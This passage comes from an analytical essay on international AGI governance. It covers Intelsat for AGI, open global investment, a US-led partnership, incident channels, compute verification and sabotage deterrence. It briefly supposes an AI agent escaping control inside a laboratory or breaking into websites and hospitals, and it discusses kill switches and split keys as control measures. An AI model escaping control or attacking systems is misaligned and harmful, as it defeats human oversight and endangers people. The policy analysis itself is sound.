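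The comparison is also weak on military use. Armed forces could launch their own secret satellites and leave Intelsat to carry telephone calls and television. Civilian AGI would be much harder to separate from a system that plans military campaigns and designs weapons. Governments also knew a great deal about satellites and owned all the rockets, whereas private companies now own almost all the AI chips. However, the United States did not need its allies' technology in 1964, and its dependence today on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips favours sharing.

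Intelsat also never prevented competition. The Soviet Union launched a small rival network in 1971, several countries and regions built their own, and undersea fibre-optic cables later took much of the telephone traffic. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. Similar competition would undermine the main safety argument for a joint AGI project, which is that nobody would be racing against it, whereas a satellite network can lose its monopoly without endangering anyone.

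### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill set out a version for AI, called "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He published it as unfinished work and expects many details to be wrong. The plan would have nine founding countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain.

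The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and then superintelligence, using training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. A large lead would let the project slow down or pause for a few months at dangerous moments.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy a further 23 per cent in stages. The remaining 10 per cent would go to every country "in good standing", which mainly means one that doesn't train large models without permission or attack the members. Half of this would be divided equally among those countries and half according to population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9 per cent, roughly half the average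 for a founder other than the United States. Forethought concedes that this is unjust to most of the world but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to keep a single country from deciding everything.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the underlying idea as giving other countries real influence over only a small number of decisions. That makes the plan much easier for an American president to accept. In the earlier example, an actor that valued shared control at 60 would share only if its chance of winning was below 60 per cent. A project in which the United States kept control of most decisions might be worth 85 to the same actor, which would then join even if it thought its chance of winning alone was 80 per cent.

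In return it would get money, foreign researchers and first claim on the best chips. The allies could also threaten to stop supplying chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project, as European countries did in aviation with Airbus. Forethought admits that such threats are far from likely today, but expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe that an intelligence explosion is close, because the allies would then fear losing all influence. But an American president with the same belief would also value American control more, so it's not obvious that shared alarm would help.

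The list of founders also weakens the allies' position. It leaves out Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, to make China more likely to join as an ordinary member. China may well stay out anyway, since an ordinary member has no way to get a veto. The allies would then have given up their strongest partner without getting China to join.

### Counting the votes

Under the plan, only countries can vote, and the United States can win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. These include what values to build into the AI, when to release a model and whether to publish its weights.

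The United States can always block a major decision, because everyone else combined has only 48 per cent. Any four of the other founders can also block one, since only five would be left in favour. New Zealand, Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea could together stop the release of a superintelligence, although they might own only about 7 per cent of the project. This gives the allies real pooled control, but they can only use it to prevent a release, never to force the project to do something the United States opposes.

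The two-thirds vote requirement is a less certain check because it depends on who owns the shares. Companies and individuals get profits but no vote, so the more shares they buy, the larger the United States' percentage of the votes. The plan also doesn't make clear whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes.

| Shares that carry votes | United States | All nine founders |
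|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23% on sale | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | 100% |

If every share carries a vote, the nine founders together have 67 per cent, barely above the two-thirds they need. If all the outside shareholders voted against them, the loss of almost any founder would defeat the proposal. But if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, more than the two-thirds needed to pass the voting test alone. Even 22 of the 23 percentage points would be enough. The United States might also have this power at the start, before anyone had bought the shares on sale, unless the rules counted unsold shares as votes.

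Requiring the founders' consent would still protect the allies in that case, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out this requirement. Under the draft, a major decision needs only two-thirds of the votes. With 67.5 per cent, the United States could choose the AI's values, publish its weights or exclude a new member without any ally's support. It could also amend the treaty, because the draft counts amendments as major decisions.

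This is probably a slip, since the main text is clear about the founders' consent, and a drafter could correct it with one sentence. Negotiators could also cap the American vote, as Intelsat did at 40 per cent, or count companies' shares as abstentions. But the slip shows that a plan can easily stop pooling control while the headline figure of 52 per cent stays the same.

The list of major decisions doesn't include whether to start the next training run, though that may be the most dangerous decision. The draft would instead regulate training through a safety policy that needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. Once the policy was in place, the United States could presumably decide by itself whether a particular run complied. An ally worried about losing control of AI would want training runs on the list.

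### Split keys and kill switches

Votes matter only if the country hosting the data centres respects them. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and an American government that had just built AGI might send in soldiers and ignore the treaty. Forethought therefore proposes technical barriers to prevent this.

One option is to encrypt the weights and divide the key among the founders, so that nobody can read them unless six of the nine agree. Cryptographers already know how to split a key like this. In the simplest version, which needs two pieces, the key is the height at which a secret straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so a single holder learns nothing about the key, but any two points determine the line and reveal the key. To require six pieces,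 cryptographers replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

Encryption protects a stored model much better than a running one. To use a model, a computer normally has to decrypt the weights, and whoever has physical control of the computer may then be able to copy them. The key holders could refuse to unlock the model, but once they had unlocked it in an American data centre, their pieces of the key would protect very little. Specially designed chips might keep the weights hidden even from the data centre's owner. Forethought proposes the split key only "if technically feasible".

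The other barrier is a kill switch in each data centre. The chips might shut down on a command from abroad, but a government could block the command by cutting the cable. Chips that need regular permission to keep running are safer. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a system in which several countries each hold a key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to shut down the machines.

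How many countries should have to act together to use the switches depends on whom the founders fear. Forethought says that the leaders of all the founding countries would have access, but doesn't specify how many would have to act. If one country could shut everything down alone, so could a hacker or a reckless prime minister there. If each of the nine countries had a 2 per cent chance of a wrongful shutdown in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 17 per cent. Requiring several countries to act would make accidents rarer, but it would also give the United States a chance to win over a few partners before breaking the agreement.

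These switches would have to work in the American data centres, and putting the other half abroad wouldn't be an adequate substitute. If the project trained models three to ten times as large as anyone would otherwise have attempted, and built data centres to match, the American half alone would have 1.5 to 5 times the computing power that the leading project would have had without the treaty. A government that seized it would therefore have more computing power than if it had never joined. It would also have time to remove or replace the locks, perhaps with the AGI's help. So kill switches could stop a sudden takeover, but probably not one by a government willing to lose a few months.

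### Open global investment

Bostrom thinks a new treaty organisation would be slow to set up and expensive for governments, so he proposes building on existing companies. In his model, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments all over the world could buy shares in them. The host country, most likely the United States, would regulate them. China could invest too, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any single country.

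The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. It would give up little else, and could still ban a dangerous product or stop the development of more advanced models until they met its safety standards. Investors would pay for everything, and current AI companies would prefer this arrangement to working as contractors for an international body. This makes it the easiest of these plans for Washington to accept.

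By the definition given earlier, open investment mainly shares the benefits. Shareholders can vote on how a company behaves, but the host government can overrule them. Their votes may also carry little weight within the company. Bostrom suggests several kinds of share, with anywhere from 1 to 1,000 votes each, though he stresses that the numbers are only an illustration. If foreigners held a million ordinary shares and the founders held a thousand of the strongest kind, each group would have a million votes, although the founders would own only about 0.1 per cent of the company. Bostrom would like the strong shares to be widely held as well, but existing founders have obvious reasons to want to keep them for themselves.

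The plan could still make racing less attractive. In the earlier example for the RAND model, being first was worth 10 and being second 4, so accelerating brought an expected gain of 1.2. If each country owned part of the other's companies, those values might be 9 and 5, and the narrower gap would reduce the gain to 0.8. Shares can narrow the financial part of the gap, but a Chinese pension fund's American shares would not protect China against an American military advantage. Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably continue their own projects, but replies that they would have even more reason to do so if the United States built AGI alone.

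Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount and one when a single person has everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 if Americans owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, while he estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. These figures support his argument about money more than they support one about influence, because a few people whose shares carry extra votes could control a company that millions of people own.

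Bostrom relies partly on investors to discourage a later takeover. Rich and well-connected people in many countries, including the United States, would lobby against a government seizure of the company because they would lose money. Companies could also hold some assets abroad and install the kill switches he describes. These measures guard against confiscation, but a government may not need to confiscate anything. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users without taking anyone's shares. Foreign investors could still receive dividends from a company whose models their own countries were not allowed to use. Bostrom foresaw such restrictions and says that treaties could supplement his model, but an investor who wants secure access would need such a treaty from the start.

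Bostrom points out that other governments might prefer Intelsat for AGI because of tax. The United States would tax an American company's profits before foreign shareholders received their share, while an international organisation could pay its members directly.

### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project of the American government, its democratic allies and leading Western companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries pay different amounts and receive different levels of access, while the United States leads and benefits most. (The F-35 also became notorious for delays and rising costs.) The partners would begin with a pilot project, then decide every year or two whether to pay for the next generation of chips and a larger training run.

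He considers giving the allies votes but expects the United States to refuse, because it might be outvoted or deadlocked. The American government would instead inform and consult its partners and then decide. The AI data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. This is consultation in the sense used above, even though the project would look much more like a joint venture than Bostrom's companies would.

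The United States would gain allied money, chips, electricity and researchers while giving up almost no control. The allies' gains are less certain. Belfield thinks their ability to object or leave would force the Americans to keep most of them reasonably satisfied, since the Netherlands could take its chipmaking machines elsewhere and a group of allies could start a competing project. He also recognises that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would find it hard to leave because they depend on the United States for defence against China.

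Britain's experience during the Second World War is discouraging. It had started its own atomic bomb programme before the Americans, but it needed the resources for other things, so it transferred its expertise to the Manhattan Project as a junior partner. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada had no part in decisions, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Britain had to restart its own programme and didn't test a weapon until 1952.

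Chips are a better bargaining tool than knowledge, because an AI project needs new ones every year or two. An ally that supplies them can refuse the next order if it dislikes how the United States used the previous chips. The ally has this leverage as long as progress depends on the next generation of chips, but loses it once the American government has an AI system powerful enough to dominate its allies or to design and build the next chips without them.

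Belfield compares his partnership with a private project and a purely American government project on seven criteria, such as safety and legitimacy. In his own judgement, the partnership comes first on five of them, second on security and last on feasibility. The claim that a joint project would be safer for the world is open to question. Belfield expects a joint project to have a clear lead over China, which would give it time for safety work, but the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* implies that a clear lead could also provoke an attack. Belfield replies that a joint project would be less frightening than a national one, because an American president could hardly persuade a dozen governments to join a surprise attack in secret. But the president wouldn't need to persuade the allies if they were only consulted.

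### Holding the leader to the deal

The plans that ask least of the United States also do least to restrain it.

| Plan | What the United States gives up | Why it might agree | What could stop a later takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Sole say over major decisions, and half of the data centres | It wins ordinary votes alone, and allies bring money and chips | Founders' vetoes, split keys and kill switches |
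| Open global investment | The option of seizing or specially taxing AI companies | Investors pay, and American law still applies | Property law, influential shareholders and assets abroad |
| Allied partnership | Some secrecy and some of the benefits | It gets allied resources and keeps the final decision | Allies can leave and withhold chips |

Bostrom's main criticism of an Intelsat for AGI is that governments would take too long to agree on it. The original Intelsat went from an American law to a signed agreement in only two years, but the group of countries was small, the United States was far ahead of the rest, and they postponed the hardest questions. The founding members of an AI version would have more to bargain with if they included chip suppliers, so their talks might well take longer.

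Postponing the hard questions would also be riskier for AGI than it was for Intelsat. The draft treaty for AGI copies Intelsat by starting with an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's European members benefited from waiting because their own technology was improving. If AGI gives the United States a growing lead, its partners will be in a weaker position when they negotiate the permanent terms. Their machines and chips are most valuable to the United States before the project begins, so they should ask for permanent votes then.

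## Agreed limits without shared ownership

Governments can also agree to limits on what they may do while each keeps sole control of its own AI. A state gives up a little secrecy by joining an incident channel, and some of its freedom to decide what to build by accepting a verified limit on training. It gives up more under deterrence by sabotage, because it has to live with a rival that could wreck any project the rival found threatening. In a coalition with a joint power to halt development, other members would have a say in when a state must stop.

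These designs can make it less valuable for governments and companies to control advanced AI themselves, or make cheating easier to detect or less rewarding, but none of them removes the desire for that control.

### Warning each other about incidents

The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 had been under discussion for almost three years. Officials first raised the idea in 2023, at a meeting in Woodside, California. The 2024 talks in Switzerland went badly, but that November both governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, the Los Angeles Times reports. The new Trump administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

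*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by September the private talks had moved away from the public statements. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. A few days later, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the first AI dialogue and placed them under the two countries' trade consultations.

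The agreement is short. The White House described the channel in one sentence, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes in full. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and the channel together as its seventh item. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel, what each side would have to disclose, or when the channel would open.

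Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These triggers would produce very different numbers of messages. The attack on Hugging Face, an American company, would meet Triolo's trigger but perhaps not Chan's.

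Bessent described a larger agenda on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department announced its new chip rule, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi nevertheless told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should do more together to guard against AI's safety risks, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. This is modest evidence that the dialogue can survive a dispute over chips.

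The Shenzhen meeting added two vague promises. The understanding about keeping humans in military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments would also have to decide what counts as a major military action, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in five seconds has taken part in the decision.

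Trump made the other promise on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. This was a change in his public position, since he had rejected new guardrails altogether two months earlier. The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for the 27th, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN.

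Washington has been fairly clear about what it won't share. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, and that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, AsiaOne reports. Trump said he wanted only "older chips" to go to China. Xi has asked for more openness, saying in September that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). That position is easier for China to take because it has fewer chips and more to gain from openness.

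The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries agree on common terms for AI risks without sharing model weights. Nuclear operators have used a similar approach since 1990. They rate accidents on an international scale that runs up to level seven, which lets them report how bad an accident is without disclosing a reactor's design. But a common scale doesn't guarantee accurate reports. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at four, then at five, and raised it to seven a month after the accident began.

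A channel with clear terms would still depend on each government's willingness to use it. Suppose that admitting to an incident does a government 10 units of harm, through embarrassment and what its rival learns. If an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, there might be a 50 per cent chance that China traces the attack, believes it was deliberate and retaliates, doing 40 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is then 20, so the American government does better to report the incident. But if the agent escapes control inside an American laboratory, the chance that China finds out and retaliates might be only 5 per cent. The expected harm from silence is then 2, and the government will probably say nothing. Governments would mostly use the channel to report accidents that the other side was likely to discover anyway, and not the near misses from which the other side could learn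 most.

An agreement to warn other governments about AI incidents can help prevent a war over an accident, but it hardly changes how much a government gains from controlling advanced AI itself. It neither exposes nor punishes a government that stays silent. It fails when a government thinks silence is safer than a warning, or when the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, for example, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A government might also claim that a deliberate attack was an accident, and the other side would need evidence from inside the attacker's laboratories to know whether that was true.

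### Limits on training that others can check

According to Roytburg, Dario Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council in September that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and only then set up a global alert system. The US and China instead began with the alert system, which was the easiest part to agree on because it doesn't restrict either country.

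A treaty limiting AI training would need something for inspectors to count, and compute is the best candidate because it is physical and expensive. The limit could be 10²⁶ operations for a single training run, the figure in the Biden administration's rule on exporting model weights. A chip like the H200 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 30,000 of them would take about 96 days to reach that limit and would use about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. With 760 such chips, the threshold in the November 2026 chip rule, the same run would take more than ten years.

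Inspectors would therefore have to check who has the chips, where the large data centres are, and what the chips inside them are doing. The available methods work much better for the first two than for the third.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | In use |
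| Sales records and location checks | Who holds which chips | Smuggled chips and those made outside the system | Partly in use |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Anything that staff don't know or fear to report | Usable now |
| Records of training that inspectors can check | Whether a run was within the limit | Chips that nobody declared | Mostly research |

Epoch AI, a research group, already estimates the size of big data centres from building permits and satellite images of their cooling equipment. Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time its messages take to reach the company's servers. A message can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. The owner could delay a reply, so a slow one doesn't prove that the chip is far away.

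Yonadav Shavit described a way to check training itself in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, a short number that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal them. The developer would keep a record of every large training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask which declared run had produced each one. They could repeat a small part of that run to see whether they got the same result. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would be evidence of secret training.

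Random checks can detect a secret run from a small sample of chips. If a country uses 1 per cent of its declared chips for the run, and each of those chips holds an incriminating fingerprint, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fingerprint. This is true whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million.

But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips were all as fast as an H200 and worked together, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. China also makes its own chips. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building their own supply, which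 he thought was many years behind. As that supply grows, sales records from Nvidia and TSMC will account for less of China's compute, and a treaty would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories too.

The limit would also go out of date. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years after a treaty took effect, a training run at the legal limit could match performance that had required eight times as much compute when the treaty began. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and the country with the most efficient methods would have a reason to refuse.

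### What inspectors would learn

Inspection can also harm the country that allows it. An inspector who learns where the chips are and how they are cooled also learns which targets to bomb in an attack. A record detailed enough to prove what a developer trained could show a competitor how to train the same model. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that many agreements fail because the monitoring needed to detect cheating would also reveal too much other information.

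Governments have reason for this fear. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi security services. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed requiring location checks, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied this. To the Chinese government, a device that proves compliance to the United States looks like a way to spy on China or disable its chips, and Americans would presumably say the same about a device made by Huawei.

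Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. A precise measurement of a warhead would reveal its design, so engineers built instruments that take the measurement but show only a green or red light. An AI version might be a sealed computer, built from parts both countries had examined, that would repeat part of a training run and report only whether it was within the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, finds that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and interviews with staff. At the time, many of the devices did not exist or had not been tested against a determined attacker.

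Inspection could be very useful even if it misses most violations. In the harder version of the Share or Keep game, keeping control while the other side shares is worth 7 and mutual sharing is worth 6. Here, sharing means obeying the limit and keeping means breaking it. If inspectors catch a violation early, the other state also abandons the limit and the two race, which is worth 2 to each. If the chance of being caught early is *d*, cheating on an honest partner is worth 7 − 5*d* on average, which is less than 6 when *d* is above 20 per cent. Inspectors who catch one violation in four early would therefore be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

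Better inspection also reduces the trust that each side needs, because a state can respond when its partner is caught cheating. If inspectors catch half of all violations in time, each state needs to be only 40 per cent sure that the other will comply. If they catch seven in eight, it needs to be about 7 per cent sure. But inspection exposes a state's secrets whether or not anyone cheats. If that exposure lowers its payoff by more than 4, the treaty is worth less to it than the race, and it won't sign.

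Verified limits mainly make cheating visible. They fail if a violator can win before inspectors find the violation, if too many chips are outside the system, or if states care more about protecting the secrets that inspections would expose than about the agreement. Setting the limit far below the dangerous level would make the first failure less likely, because a violator would have further to go. It would also ban more useful AI, making it harder to get companies to accept the limit.

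### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other without inspectors or a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. Each state knows this, so none has much to gain by trying. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker expects to be destroyed in return.

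A state could carry out the threat in steps. It might begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems. As a last resort it could bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make these steps known in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see enough to avoid misunderstandings. They also argue that a state would fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival kept control of it. VOA reports that in November 2026 Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a far smarter superintelligence.

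The proposal's advantage over a treaty is that a state doesn't have to trust its rival's promises. It also accepts that states want to control advanced AI themselves, and tries to make going alone worse for them than sharing. In the earlier example, a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning values going alone at 80 and sharing at 60. If sabotage would reduce the value of going alone to 30, going alone is worse than sharing whenever the chance of sabotage is above 40 per cent. But if sabotage would only delay the attempt and leave it worth 70, going alone is better even when sabotage is certain.

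Sabotage therefore needs to do more than cause delay, and the nuclear record is discouraging. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger and more secret weapons programme. An AI developer might recover faster than Iran or Iraq did, because it can keep copies of its weights elsewhere and continue wherever it still has chips.

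A project can also be hard to recognise. A nuclear missile launch is a clear event, while a commercial model may improve for years before anyone can tell that its owner is seeking dominance. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that states could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at AI that improves itself with no people involved. That line is clearer than "superintelligence", but people may drop out of the work gradually, and a rival would need very good spies to know when no one was still involved.

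The threat could be hard to believe if the rival might learn of the danger too late to act. Suppose that a rival expects to lose 40 from retaliation if it attacks, and 100 if the project succeeds in dominating it. It should attack only when it thinks the project has more than a 40 per cent chance of success. In a slow race it would have time to see that chance rise, but in an intelligence explosion the chance might go from 10 to 90 per cent within weeks, before its spies had reported anything. Deterrence is therefore weakest against the kind of sudden advance that makes a decisive advantage most likely, unless the rival attacks early on weak evidence, which would be dangerous in another way.

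Deterrence of this kind also conflicts with security, because it works only while each side can damage the other's data centres. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defences partly to preserve that sort of vulnerability. But if Chinese agents can easily sabotage an American data centre, they or criminals can probably also steal the model weights stored there. If the American government fixed this weakness to prevent theft, Beijing could reasonably see the repairs as preparation for a rush to build superintelligence.

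Deterrence makes seeking dominance riskier, but it doesn't help states see who is attempting it, except through spying. It fails if states cannot tell which projects to attack, if the damage is too easy to repair, or if the target doubts that the attacker would risk a war. It could also fail if a state attacked a harmless project and started the war that the threat was meant to prevent. *The Manhattan Trap* treats the same risk of attack as a reason to agree on mutual restraint. Deterrence and agreed restraint are compatible, because a government that fears sabotage has more reason to let inspectors confirm that its projects are within an agreed limit.

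### What middle powers can withhold

Every arrangement discussed so far depends mainly on the United States and China. Most other countries have almost no chance of winning the race to build advanced AI, so their choice is between shared control and control by someone else. By the earlier formula, they should accept nearly any form of sharing that is better for them than control by a rival, but it is difficult to get the leading countries to offer it.

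Some of them have something to bargain with. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines rely on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and South Korea makes most of their specialised memory. The European Union has about 450 million people, and its law requires developers of the largest models to assess them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in Britain.

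Some of these are more useful than others for stopping AI development. A supplier has the most power when no one can replace it. If South Korea refused to sell memory chips, the American company Micron would still make some, but no one could quickly replace ASML. Access to markets is a weaker tool. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe would accept costly rules to keep that revenue, but it might give it up rather than drop out of a race for superintelligence. Talent is weaker still, because democratic governments can't order citizens working in California to come home.

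Supply restrictions also work slowly. Chips already in data centres keep running, and chipmaking machines already in factories keep producing more until they need parts or service. If the leading country's compute would otherwise triple every year, a complete embargo on new chips would leave it with a third of its planned compute after one year and a ninth after two. That would be a large setback for a project that needs several more years of growth, but it would hardly affect one that could reach superintelligence with its existing chips.

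Host countries may soon have less leverage. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, WGCU reports. If he carries this out, governments that hoped to bargain with land and electricity will lose their main customers.

A leading AI country can also punish the country that acts first. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant within days, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order about seven weeks after issuing it. The United States has even more ways to press the Netherlands, such as imposing tariffs or withholding the American parts used in ASML's machines. So however good those machines are, it would be reckless for the Netherlands alone to demand a halt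 to American training runs.

A coalition could punish violations jointly. A 2026 proposal calls for one that any country can join and whose members share the power to halt AI development. Open membership matters because it lets the leaders, the United States and China, join too. The coalition could offer them chips, markets and a vote if they accepted the same rules as everyone else, whereas a closed group of middle powers could only try to slow them down.

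This would make going alone worth less. In the earlier example, a credible embargo that cut the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 50 per cent would reduce the value of going alone to 50. Sharing is worth 60, so the leader should join. An embargo that cut the chance only to 65 per cent would achieve nothing, because going alone would still be worth more than sharing. It is therefore much more important for a coalition to include the few suppliers that the leader can't replace than to have many members.

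A leader will try hardest to win over those suppliers. The United States, for example, could offer the Netherlands an exemption from tariffs, or hint that its military support for South Korea and Taiwan depends on their cooperation. It has already shown that it will make separate bargains by giving the United Arab Emirates easy terms on chips. Each coalition member might also prefer to keep selling while the others bear the embargo's losses. The coalition would need to compensate members for lost sales and promise in advance to respond together if a leader retaliated against one of them.

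China also has a coalition. Roytburg reports that in July 2026 it launched the world AI organisation Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier, and that none of the 29 countries involved was a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A government that thinks it has too little AI will be wary of an organisation whose main power is to stop more from being built. It might join if a halt applied only to the most advanced training runs and members got reliable access to existing models.

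The coalition would also need good information to use its power to halt. Members with no frontier laboratories would have to decide when a run was dangerous enough to stop, probably on evidence from the companies or governments that wanted to continue. The coalition would therefore depend on the same inspections as a treaty between the leaders, and the leaders would worry even more about their secrets because many more countries would see the results. The coalition would fail if a leader could replace what the members withhold or buy off one indispensable supplier, or if superintelligence arrived before the shortage of new chips began to constrain the leaders.
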